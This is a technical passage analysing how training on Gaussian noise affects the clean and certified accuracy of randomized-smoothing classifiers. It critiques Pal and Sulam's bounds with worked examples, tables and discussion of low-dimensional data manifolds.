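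Pal and Sulam recognize that a rising upper bound might just be loose. They respond that the bound is tight for the distributions in the ball construction, so nobody can improve it without assuming more about the data. Even if that were true, it would imply only that harm is possible for some distributions, which the ball construction had already proved by calculating the error exactly. We still couldn't conclude that harm is to be expected for a distribution we know nothing about. The same paper constructs other distributions for which training noise reduces the error, and the upper bound rises with $\alpha$ for those too.

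### Whether the bound is tight

The proof shows equality only at $\alpha=\beta=0$, and only for the version of the bound that uses the contracted sets themselves. At zero noise, the sets don't contract and they cover the whole space, so both sides are zero, and the equality is no evidence of how the bound behaves when there is noise.

The bound can be checked directly on a one-dimensional case of the ball construction, where the balls are intervals. The data are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Class 1 has probability 0.75 between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and probability 0 elsewhere. The training noise and the smoothing noise are both uniform from −0.03 to 0.03. Training moves each of the four class boundaries inwards by 0.01, and the smoothing vote does not move them further. Predicting class 0 on the resulting strips raises the error rate there from 0.25 to 0.75, so the excess risk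 is $4\times0.01\times0.5=2\%$. In the theorem, $r_\alpha=0.02$ and $r_\beta=0.015$, so each of the five intervals loses 0.035 at each end and the bound is 35%.

There are two sources of slack here. One is the assumption that the smoothed classifier errs on everything outside the contracted sets. For any classifier $g$, the exact excess risk over the Bayes classifier $f_0$ is

$$R(g)-R(f_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|2h(X)-1|\;\mathbf 1\{g(X)\ne f_0(X)\}\Big],$$

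so a point costs nothing unless the two classifiers disagree on it, and costs little if its label is nearly a coin toss. The other source is the demand that a whole ball around $x$ lie in one region. Noise leaves a flat boundary with certain labels where it was, yet the proof discards a strip of width $r_\alpha+r_\beta$ on both sides of it.

Inscribing balls adds a third loss, even without noise. Suppose data are spread evenly over a unit square and a central disc of radius 0.3 is class 1, with all labels certain. The area around the disc has a hole in it, so the theorem requires a cut. A vertical and a horizontal line through the centre divide this area into four quarters. The disc holds 28.3% of the data. The largest circle that fits in each quarter has radius 0.169, and the four together hold 35.7%. The other 36% of the data lies outside every ball, so the bound allows 36% added error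 at zero noise, although the true added error is zero.

Adding Gaussian noise of 0.05 widens the gap. The true values below are approximations based on how far a blur moves the edge of a disc.

| Noise | True excess risk | Bound from the contracted sets, no cut | Bound from inscribed balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Vote only, β = 0.05 | 0.8% | 44% | 67% |
| Training and vote, α = β = 0.05 | 1.6% | 83% | 86% |

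Cutting the square into more pieces would lower the first entry in the last column, since small balls can fill the gaps between large ones. But any ball with a radius below 0.118 vanishes in the bottom row, so the extra pieces would help least where there is noise.

### The bound for images

The table covers two-dimensional data, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3072 dimensions. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the images lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and no ball inside it has a radius above 0.5. At $\alpha=\beta=0.25$, when each image's label is certain, the theorem subtracts 27.7 from each radius, half for training and half for the vote. No balls remain, so the theorem guarantees only that the added error is at most 100%.

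Smaller noise doesn't solve the problem. The reduction is about $(\alpha+\beta)\sqrt{3072}$, which passes 0.5 once $\alpha+\beta$ exceeds about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. Even with no training noise, the radius that could be certified with a $\beta$ that small and 100,000 noisy copies is at most 0.034.

Noisy images leave the cube, but extending the regions beyond it to hold larger balls gains almost nothing at these noise levels. Every possible image is within about 27.7 of the uniformly mid-grey image at the centre of the cube. An image counts as safe only if everything within 27.7 of it belongs to its own class. So, except for images whose pixel values are almost all 0 or 1, any safe image must belong to the same class as the mid-grey image.

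The failure comes from the inscribed balls, which leave room for the full length of the noise in every direction, although only about 0.25 of it falls along any single direction. An earlier line of the proof requires only that enough of the noise land inside the confident region, whatever its shape. This condition introduces no slack when the boundary is flat and the labels are certain, but it gives no simple formula, and applying it requires knowing the regions.

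### Classifiers that are not perfectly learned

Real training doesn't find the ideal score. Pal and Sulam extend the bound to any learned score $g$ by adding one term:

$$\Delta(g)\ \le\ \Delta(\alpha,\beta)+p_X\big((h*p_\alpha)(X)\ne g(X)\big).$$

As written, the term counts any difference between the two scores, however small. A network whose score is off by one part in a million everywhere makes the term equal to 1, even if it classifies every input correctly. Comparing the thresholded answers instead of the scores would fix this.

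The other, more serious fault is that the term compares the two functions at clean inputs $X$, while the vote uses their values at noisy copies of $X$. For images, these copies are 13.9 away from $X$. A network could match the ideal score on clean images and give arbitrary answers everywhere else. The extra term would then be practically zero, but the vote would consist entirely of arbitrary answers. The last line of the derivation, which goes from disagreement between the two votes to disagreement at $X$, is therefore false in general.

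A valid term accounts for how close the vote is. Let $D(x)$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ on which the learned and the ideal base classifiers give different answers, and let $s(x)$ be the ideal classifier's share of votes for class 1. The two votes can differ only if $D(x)\ge|s(x)-\tfrac12|$, so the share of inputs that meet this condition can replace the term. To keep $D(x)$ small, the learned classifier has to classify noisy inputs well, which is the usual reason for training on noise.

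Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, deal with the learning problem more directly. They bound the gap between performance on the training set and on new data, for a vote taken over random changes to both the input and the network's weights. With $m$ training examples, the error on new data exceeds a stricter version of the training error by at most

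$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution of the weights from one fixed in advance. This is again a ceiling on error. For 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, it stays below 100% only if KL is below about 3,100, which for a network with a million weights leaves 0.003 per weight.

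### What a ceiling on clean accuracy would need

Proving that training on noise must reduce accuracy requires a lower bound on $\Delta$. By the exact formula above, that means finding a set of inputs with substantial data and fairly certain labels on which the smoothed classifier must disagree with the Bayes classifier. Such a bound cannot depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alone, because $\Delta$ is zero at every noise level when the data are evenly spread, the labels are certain and there is a single flat boundary. The bound must also depend on the shape of the regions, as it does for balls.

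The vote alone does not limit clean accuracy either. For any finite set of distinct images with any labels, some base classifier gives every image a majority for its own label, at any $\beta$, because Gaussian densities centred on different points are linearly independent functions. This classifier may be very complicated, its majorities tiny and its certified radii close to zero, and training would be unlikely to find it. But because it exists, any upper limit on clean accuracy must come from how the base classifier was trained or from requiring a certified radius.

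The closest published results start from Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) proves that blurring a data distribution never lowers its Bayes error. At each blurred point, the best classifier must choose one class for all the inputs that the blur has mixed together, whereas before the blur it could choose a class for each input separately. Noise-augmented training uses such a blurred distribution, so this result puts an upper bound on the base classifier's accuracy on noisy inputs.

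The bound does not limit the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean points. For example, suppose half of the data is at −0.1 in one class and half is at 0.1 in the other, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.25. The best possible classifier of noisy points has its boundary at 0 and errs 34% of the time. The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each clean point. Since 66% of those copies fall on the correct side of the boundary, it classifies every clean point correctly.

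Zhang and Sun also derive a ceiling for certified robust accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the classifier provably gives the right class at every point within a set distance. An input whose own label is uncertain cannot meet their strictest version of that standard, so with ten classes the robust error is at least 10/9 of the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10 they calculate a ceiling of 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best existing method in 2023. The ceiling depends on densities they estimated from the images, which is difficult in 3072 dimensions. A classifier can exceed 67.49% accuracy on clean images without contradicting this ceiling, because it may be right at an image and wrong at some point nearby.

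*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) relaxes the standard to probabilistic robustness, which allows a classifier to be wrong at a small share of the points near an input. The optimal error under this standard is at least the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller distance. Probabilistic robustness is closer to a majority vote, which can be correct even if just under half of the noisy copies are misclassified, but this bound also limits accuracy in a neighbourhood.

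An actual upper limit on clean accuracy appears in *UTOPIA* (2026), a paper about altering tables of data so that models trained on them fail on unaltered data. The model is linear, and the Gaussian noise goes on its weights instead of its inputs. If $\mathbf w_c$ is the part of the weight vector that responds to the genuine signal, average accuracy on clean data is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mathbf w_c\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

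The alteration makes the trained model rely on a false signal, which shrinks $\|\mathbf w_c\|$ towards zero and lowers the accuracy ceiling towards 50%. But this ceiling applies to the average accuracy of a single noisy prediction. A majority vote over many draws of the weights could exceed it, because the noise is symmetric and the vote would therefore return the noiseless model's answer.

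## The case that training on noise helps when regions of a class lie close together

The standard choice of equal noise in training and in the vote, $\alpha=\beta$, comes with a guarantee on clean error that holds for any data. For a given distribution, this guarantee is often too loose to show whether training noise is better than none. Pal and Sulam answer that question for a particular kind of distribution, in which the regions of one class lie close together compared with the reach of the noise.

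### Twice the error on noisy inputs

Let $e(x,y)=\mathbb{P}[f(x+V)\ne y]$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ that the base classifier gets wrong, with $V$ at the smoothing level $\beta$. Suppose the smoothed classifier $g$ returns a wrong class at $x$. That class got at least as many votes as the right one, so the right one got at most half, and $e(x,y)\ge\tfrac12$. Therefore

$$\mathbf 1\{g(x)\ne y\}\ \le\ 2\,e(x,y),$$

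and averaging over the data gives

$$R(g)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{P}\big[f(X+V)\ne Y\big].$$

So the clean error of the smoothed classifier is at most twice the base classifier's error on noisy inputs. This bound holds for any data density, shape of the regions, degree of label certainty and number of classes.

The inequality is older than smoothing. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) credits it to Langford and Shawe-Taylor in 2002 and derives it from Markov's inequality, for a vote among many different classifiers. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) also bounds a vote's error using the average error of the voters. Smoothing uses only one classifier, which votes once on each noisy copy of the input.

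When $\alpha=\beta$, the learner trains on the same noisy inputs that appear on the right-hand side of the bound. A perfect learner finds the classifier with the lowest error on these inputs, so no other classifier has a smaller bound. Training at any other noise level minimizes the error for a different amount of noise than the bound uses.

Cohen and colleagues justified $\alpha=\beta$ with a similar argument about softmax scores, whereas the factor of two applies to the vote itself. Mohapatra and colleagues restate the softmax argument but call the noisy training loss a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's loss. It is an upper bound by Jensen's inequality, and the argument needs an upper bound because minimizing a lower bound would not limit the smoothed classifier's loss.

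The same reasoning covers certified accuracy. A correct answer has a certified radius of at least $r$ if the right class gets at least $\Phi(r/\beta)$ of the votes. Any input that doesn't meet this condition has $e>\Phi(-r/\beta)$, so the share of such inputs is at most the noisy error divided by $\Phi(-r/\beta)$. This bound is 2 times the noisy error at $r=0$ and 6.3 times at $r=\beta$. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.50, Cohen and colleagues found lower certified accuracy when they trained at a different noise level, and too little noise seemed worse than too much. Jeong and Shin train the base classifier to give consistent predictions across noisy copies of an input. They argue that under randomized smoothing, adversarial robustness should be rethought in terms of how well a classifier generalizes to noisy inputs.

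### What the guarantee can and cannot decide

In some cases the bound shows a large benefit. Suppose 90% of the data is at 0 and belongs to class 1, and the rest is split equally between −0.1 and 0.1 and belongs to class 0. The smoothing noise is Gaussian with $\beta=0.25$. A classifier trained without noise can put its boundaries halfway between the points, at −0.05 and 0.05. Only 16% of the noisy copies of 0 land between these boundaries, so the vote returns class 0 at all three points and is wrong on 90% of the data.

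With training at $\alpha=0.25$, a classifier that always predicts class 1 errs on 10% of noisy inputs. The best classifier therefore errs on at most 10% of them, and the smoothed classifier's clean error is at most 20%. The actual clean error is 10%, because the learner assigns every input from −1.85 to 1.85 to class 1.

The bound is loosest when many votes are close. To see why, let $a$ be the base classifier's average noisy error on inputs where the vote is right, and $b$ its average on inputs where the vote is wrong. Then

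$$\mathbb{P}\big[f(X+V)\ne Y\big]=\big(1-R(g)\big)\,a+R(g)\,b.$$

*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) splits the average error of a set of voters in the same way. The factor of two comes from assuming the worst values, $a=0$ and $b=\tfrac12$. If the base classifier is right on 51% of the noisy copies of every input, its noisy error is 49% and the bound is 98%, even though the clean error is zero. With ten classes, the right class can win with 11% of the votes if the other nine share the rest equally, so the clean error can be zero even when the noisy error is 89%.

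The one-dimensional data that Mohapatra and colleagues used to argue against training on noise are an example of what this slack can hide. With both noise levels at 0.25, the two ways of training compare as follows.

| | Error on noisy inputs | Bound on clean error | Actual clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 0.25 | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Trained without noise | 41% | 82% | 0% |

Training on noise reduces the noisy error, as it must, but only by one point, while the clean error rises by 44 points. Minimizing an upper bound on a quantity doesn't necessarily minimize the quantity itself.

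The bound also can't fall below twice the clean Bayes error. Zhang and Sun show that blurring never lowers the Bayes error, so the best possible noisy error is at least the clean Bayes error. If the clean Bayes error is 5%, the bound can't guarantee a clean error below 10%.

### Four conditions under which training noise helps

Theorem 4.3 compares training noise with no training noise directly. Pal and Sulam look for a distribution and a pair of noise levels, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, that satisfy four conditions for some small $\varepsilon\ge0$:

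1. Without training noise, the vote at level $\beta_0$ returns class 0 everywhere.
2. The base classifier trained at level $\alpha_0$ returns class 1 on all of the data except a share of at most $\varepsilon$.
3. After the vote, the smoothed version of that classifier still returns class 1, except on a further share of at most $\varepsilon$.
4. More than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the data belongs to class 1.

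Without training noise, the smoothed classifier misclassifies all of class 1, so its error is more than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. With training noise, it can err only on class 0, which makes up less than $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ of the data, and on the exceptional shares, which add up to at most $2\varepsilon$. Its error is therefore less than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$.

In this theorem, training on noise changes the smoothed classifier from one that returns class 0, the minority class, for every input to one that returns class 1, the majority class, for nearly every input. This reduces clean error, but the theorem includes no case in which training noise makes the vote better at distinguishing the two classes.

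### The gap example

To show that the four conditions are compatible, Pal and Sulam give a one-dimensional example. The data are spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.25. Points between −0.02 and 0.02 belong to class 0, and the rest of the data belong to class 1. All labels are certain, and the noise is uniform with total width $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in the vote. The calculation counts everything outside the data range as class 0. The result depends on that choice, as a later section explains.

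With $\beta=0.93$ and no training noise, the smoothing noise around $x=0$ covers an interval of length 0.93, which contains both positive regions. Their total length is 0.46, so class 1 gets $0.46/0.93=49.5\%$ of the votes and loses. It gets even fewer closer to the ends of the data range. The vote therefore returns class 0 everywhere and misclassifies all of class 1, which is $0.46/0.50=92\%$ of the data.

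With training noise of $\alpha=0.1$, the noise around any point in the gap covers an interval of length 0.1, of which 0.04 is gap and 0.06 is class 1. The score is therefore 0.6 throughout the gap, and the base classifier returns class 1 there. At the outer ends of the data range, exactly half of the noise falls outside, so those boundaries don't move. The base classifier now returns class 1 on an unbroken interval of length 0.50.

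With the gap filled, class 1 gets $0.50/0.93=53.8\%$ of the votes at $x=0$, a narrow majority that it keeps up to the ends of the data range, where the vote is exactly even. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 on all of the data and errs only in the gap, which holds 8% of the data. Accuracy rises from 0% to 100% on class 1 and falls from 100% to 0% on class 0.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on $\beta$. Working through the same example at other smoothing levels gives these clean errors.

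| Smoothing noise β | No training noise | Training noise α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | 0% | 8% |
| 0.08 to 0.46 | 8% | 8% |
| 0.46 to 0.92 | 24% | 8% |
| 0.92 to 1.00 | 92% | 8% |
| Above 1.00 | 92% | 92% |

When $\beta$ is small, the vote does not fill the gap but training on noise does, so training on noise only does harm. From $\beta = 0.08$ upwards, the vote fills the gap even without training noise. Above 0.46, noise added to points near either end of the data range can move them into the gap. Class 1 then loses enough votes that the vote misclassifies a strip at each end as class 0. The 84-point difference occurs only when $\beta$ is between 0.92 and 1.00.

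The benefit also requires a suitable training noise $\alpha$. At $\beta=0.93$, any $\alpha$ between 0.08 and 0.46 gives an error of 8%. Noise below 0.08 doesn't fill the gap, and noise above 0.46 moves the outer boundaries inwards, so in both cases the error stays at 92%.

Matched noise, $\alpha=\beta=0.93$, would therefore not help. This contradicts the factor-of-two bound. A classifier that always predicts 1 errs on 8% of noisy inputs, so matched training can't lead to a clean error above 16%. The contradiction arises because the formula $h*\varphi_\alpha$ treats the empty space outside the data as if it were full of class 0 data.

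The effect in this example is smaller with Gaussian noise, which is the noise used for Euclidean-distance certificates. Class 1 always loses the vote at the very ends of the data range, because more than half of the noisy copies there fall outside its region. With a smoothing standard deviation of 0.30, training noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 fills the gap and reduces the clean error from 53% to 28%.

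### Why a wider gap removes the benefit

Let the gap have width $\zeta$ and keep $\alpha=0.1$. As long as the training noise covers the whole gap, the score at its centre is $(\alpha-\zeta)/\alpha$, which is at least one half only if $\zeta\le\alpha/2=0.05$. If the gap is wider, the base classifier returns class 0 at the centre. The edge of the gap doesn't move, because half of the noise there falls on each side. Training on noise therefore produces exactly the same base classifier for these wider gaps as training without it.

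With a gap of 0.06 and $\beta=0.93$, for instance, the smoothed classifier returns class 0 everywhere and has an error of 88%, with or without this training noise. But at a gap of exactly 0.05, training noise still reduces the error from 90% to 10%.

More training noise can fill a wider gap, though. Pal and Sulam's conditions for the example amount to $2\zeta\le\alpha\le0.5-\zeta$. The lower limit ensures the noise fills the gap, and the upper limit keeps the outer boundaries in place. Both can hold as long as $\zeta$ is at most one sixth, a third of the data range. With a gap of 0.16, $\alpha=0.33$ and $\beta=0.9$, training noise reduces the error from 68% to 32%. So the limit of $\alpha/2$ applies to a given level of training noise, and a higher level can still help when the gap is wider.

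### Large and small separation

Whether a gap is wide depends on the noise. In the example, the training noise can move a point by at most $\alpha/2$, so the benefit ends when the noise can no longer carry a point from one positive region to the other. The gaps in the ball construction of Theorem 4.1 are too wide for that, so each ball shrinks separately. With narrower gaps, noise from neighbouring regions overlaps between them, and training can join the regions before the vote.

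The two theorems use different measures of separation. The ball construction uses the smallest distance between any two positive regions, because every pair has to be out of reach. Theorem 4.3 uses the largest distance, and an informal summary of both results uses the average. These distances are equal when there are only two regions, but they can differ greatly when there are many. In a grid of tightly packed squares, for example, neighbours may almost touch while squares at opposite corners lie a whole domain apart. The largest distance is then big, even though training noise could easily fill every gap. The distance from each region to its nearest neighbours would better indicate whether the gaps will fill.

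Pal and Sulam argue that the fourth condition keeps the interference distance small, since positive regions that hold more than half of the data can't be far apart in a bounded domain. On its own, this condition is a weak restriction, because in the gap example it allows any gap up to half of the data range. The requirement that training noise fill the gap is much stricter.

### Discs placed at random

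Pal and Sulam also tested the effect of separation numerically. They drew 500 random centres one at a time in a 100 by 100 square, and placed a positive disc of radius 10 at each centre that was more than $\zeta+20$ from the centres of all discs already placed. Any two discs were therefore at least $\zeta$ apart. They generated several such arrangements for each value of $\zeta$. For three increasing levels of $\beta$, they plotted the excess risk with training noise minus the excess risk without it, $\Delta(\alpha,\beta)-\Delta(0,\beta)$, against $\alpha$ from 0 to 20. Training noise helps where this difference is negative.

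At a separation of $\zeta=3$, no amount of training noise helped at any $\beta$. At smaller separations, training noise helped once $\beta$ was large enough. This matches the gap example, where training noise helps only when the vote would otherwise lower accuracy on class 1.

The value of 3 may be a misprint for 30, since the arrangements that Pal and Sulam illustrate have separations of 0, 10, 20 and 30. If 3 is correct, Theorem 4.1 explains only a small part of the result, because it requires both noise radii to be below the gap and most of the plotted values of $\alpha$ are above 3.

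Raising $\zeta$ in this experiment moves the class 1 discs apart and also shrinks the total area they cover. Discs placed at random without overlapping stop fitting when they cover about 55% of a large area, and a required gap between them lowers that share. Class 1 therefore fills about half of the square at $\zeta=0$ and only around a tenth at $\zeta=30$. If the data are spread evenly, class 1 becomes rarer as $\zeta$ rises, and that alone could remove the benefit of training on noise. Keeping the covered area constant while moving the discs apart would separate the two effects.

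The experiment plots the error of the idealized classifier obtained from $h*\varphi_\alpha$, the same formula that the theorems use. This shows what the formula implies for arrangements too complicated to work out by hand, but it doesn't test whether a network trained on noisy samples would behave that way.

### From the constructions to real data

Theorem 4.3 proves that training on noise reduces clean error for some distributions at some noise levels. It gives neither a value of $\zeta$ below which training on noise helps for data in general nor a formula for the best $\alpha$. The noise levels in its example differ by a factor of nine, which led Pal and Sulam to question the usual choice of $\alpha=\beta$. The factor-of-two argument doesn't rule out a better choice, because $\alpha=\beta$ minimizes only the bound.

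Pal and Sulam conjecture that regions of the same class lie close together in natural data. As support, they cite their finding that some training noise always helped on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, noise training could help even if the regions were far apart, because a network trained only on clean images has never learned to classify noisy ones. Measuring the interference distance of real images would test the conjecture more directly, but Pal and Sulam leave open how to do that efficiently.

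## The case that a low-dimensional data manifold removes most of the cost

The calculations so far add noise in a space that the data fill, or that a formula treats as full. Images occupy almost none of their space, and an array of 3072 random pixel values almost always looks like static. On the third view of noise training, worst-case bounds are therefore a poor guide to images. Most of the noise added to an image points away from the data, in directions where there is no other class to confuse the image with, so a good classifier can discount it.

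Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, make this argument about robustness in general. Theorists have proved that every classifier is vulnerable to attack on broad families of distributions, yet people easily recognize slightly altered photographs. Pal and colleagues respond that the impossibility results are too general to apply to natural data. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, also start from the hypothesis that images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. They cite evidence that the perturbations most useful to an attacker point away from this manifold, and conclude that removing those directions should make a classifier more robust.

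Neither paper calculates how noise training affects clean error on such data. For a flat manifold, the calculation is short and gives an exact result.

### Data in a linear subspace

Suppose every clean input lies in a linear subspace $S$ with $k$ dimensions, inside the full space with $d$. Split a noisy point $z$ into its projection onto the subspace, $z_S$, and the remainder, $z_\perp$, which is perpendicular to it. For any clean point $x$ in $S$, Pythagoras' theorem gives $\|z-x\|^2=\|z_S-x\|^2+\|z_\perp\|^2$. The Gaussian density therefore splits into two factors:

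$$\varphi_\alpha(z-x)=\varphi^{(k)}_\alpha(z_S-x)\;\varphi^{(d-k)}_\alpha(z_\perp).$$

The second factor doesn't contain $x$. Now put this into the formula for what a perfect learner finds, with $\mu$ for the distribution of the clean data (which has no density in $d$ dimensions). The second factor comes out of both integrals and cancels:

$$\mathbb{P}[Y=1\mid Z=z]=\frac{\int h(x)\,\varphi^{(k)}_\alpha(z_S-x)\,d\mu(x)}{\int \varphi^{(k)}_\alpha(z_S-x)\,d\mu(x)}.$$

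So the ideal noise-trained classifier projects its input onto the subspace and ignores the normal noise. For CIFAR-10 with $k=30$, the exponential in the cancelled factor is typically around $e^{-1521}$, but it scales down the likelihood of every candidate clean image equally.

The vote also reduces to the subspace. A noisy copy $x+V$ of a clean point projects to $x+V_S$, where $V_S$ is Gaussian noise of level $\beta$ in $k$ dimensions. The smoothed classifier therefore gives each clean input the same label it would get if training and voting both took place inside the subspace. For every $\alpha>0$ and every $\beta$, the clean error is that of a $k$-dimensional problem and does not depend on $d$.

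The certificate also improves, because only the part of an attack that lies along the subspace can change the ideal classifier's votes. The certified region therefore extends without limit in every direction normal to the subspace. Pfrommer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers that explicitly project their inputs. Projecting or denoising each noisy copy before classifying it can also reduce the effect of noise normal to the subspace, although *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes some loss of performance to the remaining distance between denoised and clean data.

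Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that applying any fixed operation to the noisy copies after the draw leaves the ordinary certificate valid. But discarding copies based on where they land, and counting votes only among the rest, can make it invalid. In one of their examples, the usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19 at an input only 0.10 from the decision boundary.

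The cancellation requires Gaussian noise and the ratio formula rather than the plain convolution $h*\varphi_\alpha$. If the noise is uniform on a ball, as in Theorem 4.1, a copy that lands far from the subspace can't have moved as far along it, so its normal distance carries information.

Real images would at best lie near a subspace. Variation in the normal directions does no harm if it is independent of both position in the subspace and class, because the factor still cancels. But a direction in which the data vary only slightly can cause errors if it distinguishes the classes. Suppose that the classes differ only in one coordinate, which is 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, and that one class is nine times as common. At $\alpha=0.25$ the perfect learner moves its boundary 1.37 towards the rarer class, which puts the boundary beyond that class, and the vote doesn't move it back.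 The smoothed classifier then misclassifies the whole of the rarer class, although a classifier trained without noise could separate the two perfectly.

### The shrinking ball again

Take a ball of class 1 with radius 10, surrounded by class 0, with data spread evenly over both and noise levels $\alpha=\beta=0.25$. If the data fill all 3072 dimensions, the vote alone destroys the ball. If they fill a 30-dimensional subspace, and the ball is a ball within it, the radius after training and voting is about

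$$\sqrt{100-(0.25^2+0.25^2)\times 30}=9.8.$$

A loss of 2% in radius sounds negligible, but volume is a less flattering measure even in 30 dimensions.

| Dimensions the data fill | Final radius | Volume left by the vote alone | Volume left by noise training and the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 97% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.8 | 76% | 57% |
| 100 | 9.4 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 3072 | vanishes | none | none |

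At $k=30$, smoothing still misclassifies 43% of the ball's data, and noise training accounts for nearly half of that loss. At $k=100$, smoothing misclassifies almost all the data. For this ball and this noise, "low-dimensional" therefore has to mean a few dozen dimensions, not hundreds. The ball's data are evenly spread, however, and a class whose images gather well inside its region would lose less.

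The upper bound in Pal and Sulam's Theorem 4.2 also improves only a little. In 30 dimensions it would subtract 2.7 from the radius of each inscribed ball instead of 27.7. A 30-dimensional slice of the cube of images can hold a ball of radius up to 5.1, so the bound is no longer automatically 100%. But if the data were spread evenly through a ball of that radius, only about one part in $10^{10}$ of the data would lie inside the smaller ball, and the bound would still be almost 100%.

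### Answers that the data do not determine

A classifier trained without noise does not have this protection. Its training data determine its answers only on the subspace, but almost every noisy copy used in the vote lies off it. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) makes an early version of this point when it describes the training objective as "essentially agnostic to the network's behavior outside the data subspace".

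Suppose the subspace contains two equally common classes, with data spread symmetrically on either side of a flat boundary. One classifier with zero clean error projects its input onto the subspace and checks which side of the boundary it is on. Another gives the same answers on the subspace but returns class 1 everywhere else. The second also has zero clean error, but under the vote it returns class 1 for every input and is wrong on half of them. The excess risk $\Delta(0,\beta)$ can therefore be 0% or 50%, depending on which of the two the learner finds. With any nonzero training noise, a perfect learner must find the first.

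There is only one positive region here and no gap to fill, so closely packed regions can't explain why noise training helps.

What does an actual network do off the subspace? Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study a network with one hidden layer, training the weights into that layer by gradient descent. Each update to a neuron's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs. All of those inputs lie in the subspace, so the updates do too, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. Let $a$ be the fraction of hidden neurons that are active at a clean input. Melamed and colleagues prove that the network's output there has a gradient in the normal directions of length at least

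$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,(d-k)}{2d}},$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-(d-k)/16}$ over the starting weights. With half the neurons active, $k=30$ and $d=3072$, that is about 0.5. They also prove that a single normal direction exists along which an attacker can flip the answer at any given clean input, with high probability.

The second theorem is hard to apply at the size of CIFAR-10. Its conditions limit the network to eight hidden neurons. If a quarter of all neurons are both active and push the output towards the other class, the attack it guarantees can be as long as 45 times the network's output, while no two images are more than 55.4 apart.

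A vote also uses random noise, which is much weaker than a chosen attack. Melamed and colleagues give an upper bound of about 1 on the same gradient here. To a first approximation, Gaussian noise of level 0.25 then shifts the output randomly, with a standard deviation between 0.12 and 0.25. A two-layer network with outputs well above 1 would mostly keep its answers. The theorems show that the data don't determine the network's answers off the subspace, but they don't show that the vote must go wrong. The evidence that it does is experimental. For example, when Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks trained without noise, accuracy fell to zero on eight CIFAR-10 classes.

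Melamed and colleagues show two ways to reduce the leftover weights without noise. One is to start with smaller random weights. The other is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and multiplies the leftover weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps with step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$. For $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.0005$ and 78,000 steps, the factor is 0.02. Engineers commonly use weight decay anyway, so leftover starting weights are probably only part of the reason image classifiers trained without noise fail under the vote.

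In the subspace model, a perfect learner would need very little training noise. Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so even $\alpha=0.001$ would determine the learner's answers throughout the space while adding almost no tangent noise. A real network learns mainly where its samples fall. At $\alpha=0.05$ and $k=30$, the training copies lie about 2.8 from the subspace, and the copies in a vote at $\beta=0.25$ lie about 13.8 from it, so the network would have to extrapolate. Setting $\alpha$ close to $\beta$ avoids this extrapolation but adds more tangent noise. One could instead train with strong normal noise and weak tangent noise. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, study noise in the normal directions as a way to regularize a network, and also report side effects in training.

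### Curved manifolds

If the manifold is curved, its normal directions vary from point to point, so the exact cancellation fails. It still holds for directions perpendicular to the span of the data, but such a manifold can span very many dimensions even if it has few itself.

A comparison between two data points shows how much of the argument survives. Let $z=x_1+V$ be a noisy copy of $x_1$, and let $x_2$ be another data point at distance $D$. The log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better $x_1$ explains $z$ than $x_2$ does, is

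$$\log\frac{\varphi_\alpha(z-x_1)}{\varphi_\alpha(z-x_2)}=\frac{\|z-x_2\|^2-\|z-x_1\|^2}{2\alpha^2}=\frac{D^2}{2\alpha^2}+\frac{D}{\alpha}\,G,$$

where $G$ is the component of the noise along the line joining the two points, divided by $\alpha$. It is a standard normal number. The rest of the noise drops out, and neither $d$ nor the shape of the manifold appears. At $\alpha=0.25$, the wrong point looks likelier 2.3% of the time if $D=1$ and 0.003% of the time if $D=2$.

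In a flat subspace, the lines between data points all lie in the same $k$ directions. On a curved manifold they can point anywhere, including along a normal at $x_1$ if the manifold folds back and another sheet lies that way. Noise along that normal then matters, but its size is $\alpha$, whereas the full normal noise has length $\alpha\sqrt{d-k}$.

The number of rival points also matters, because each one adds a chance that the noise points toward it. Suppose $N$ rivals, each as common as $x_1$, lie at least $D$ away from it. Adding up these chances shows that $x_1$ nearly always outweighs all the rivals combined once $D$ is somewhat above $\alpha\sqrt{8\ln N}$. For instance, with $10^{20}$ rivals at a distance of 5, $x_1$ fails to outweigh them less than 0.2% of the time.

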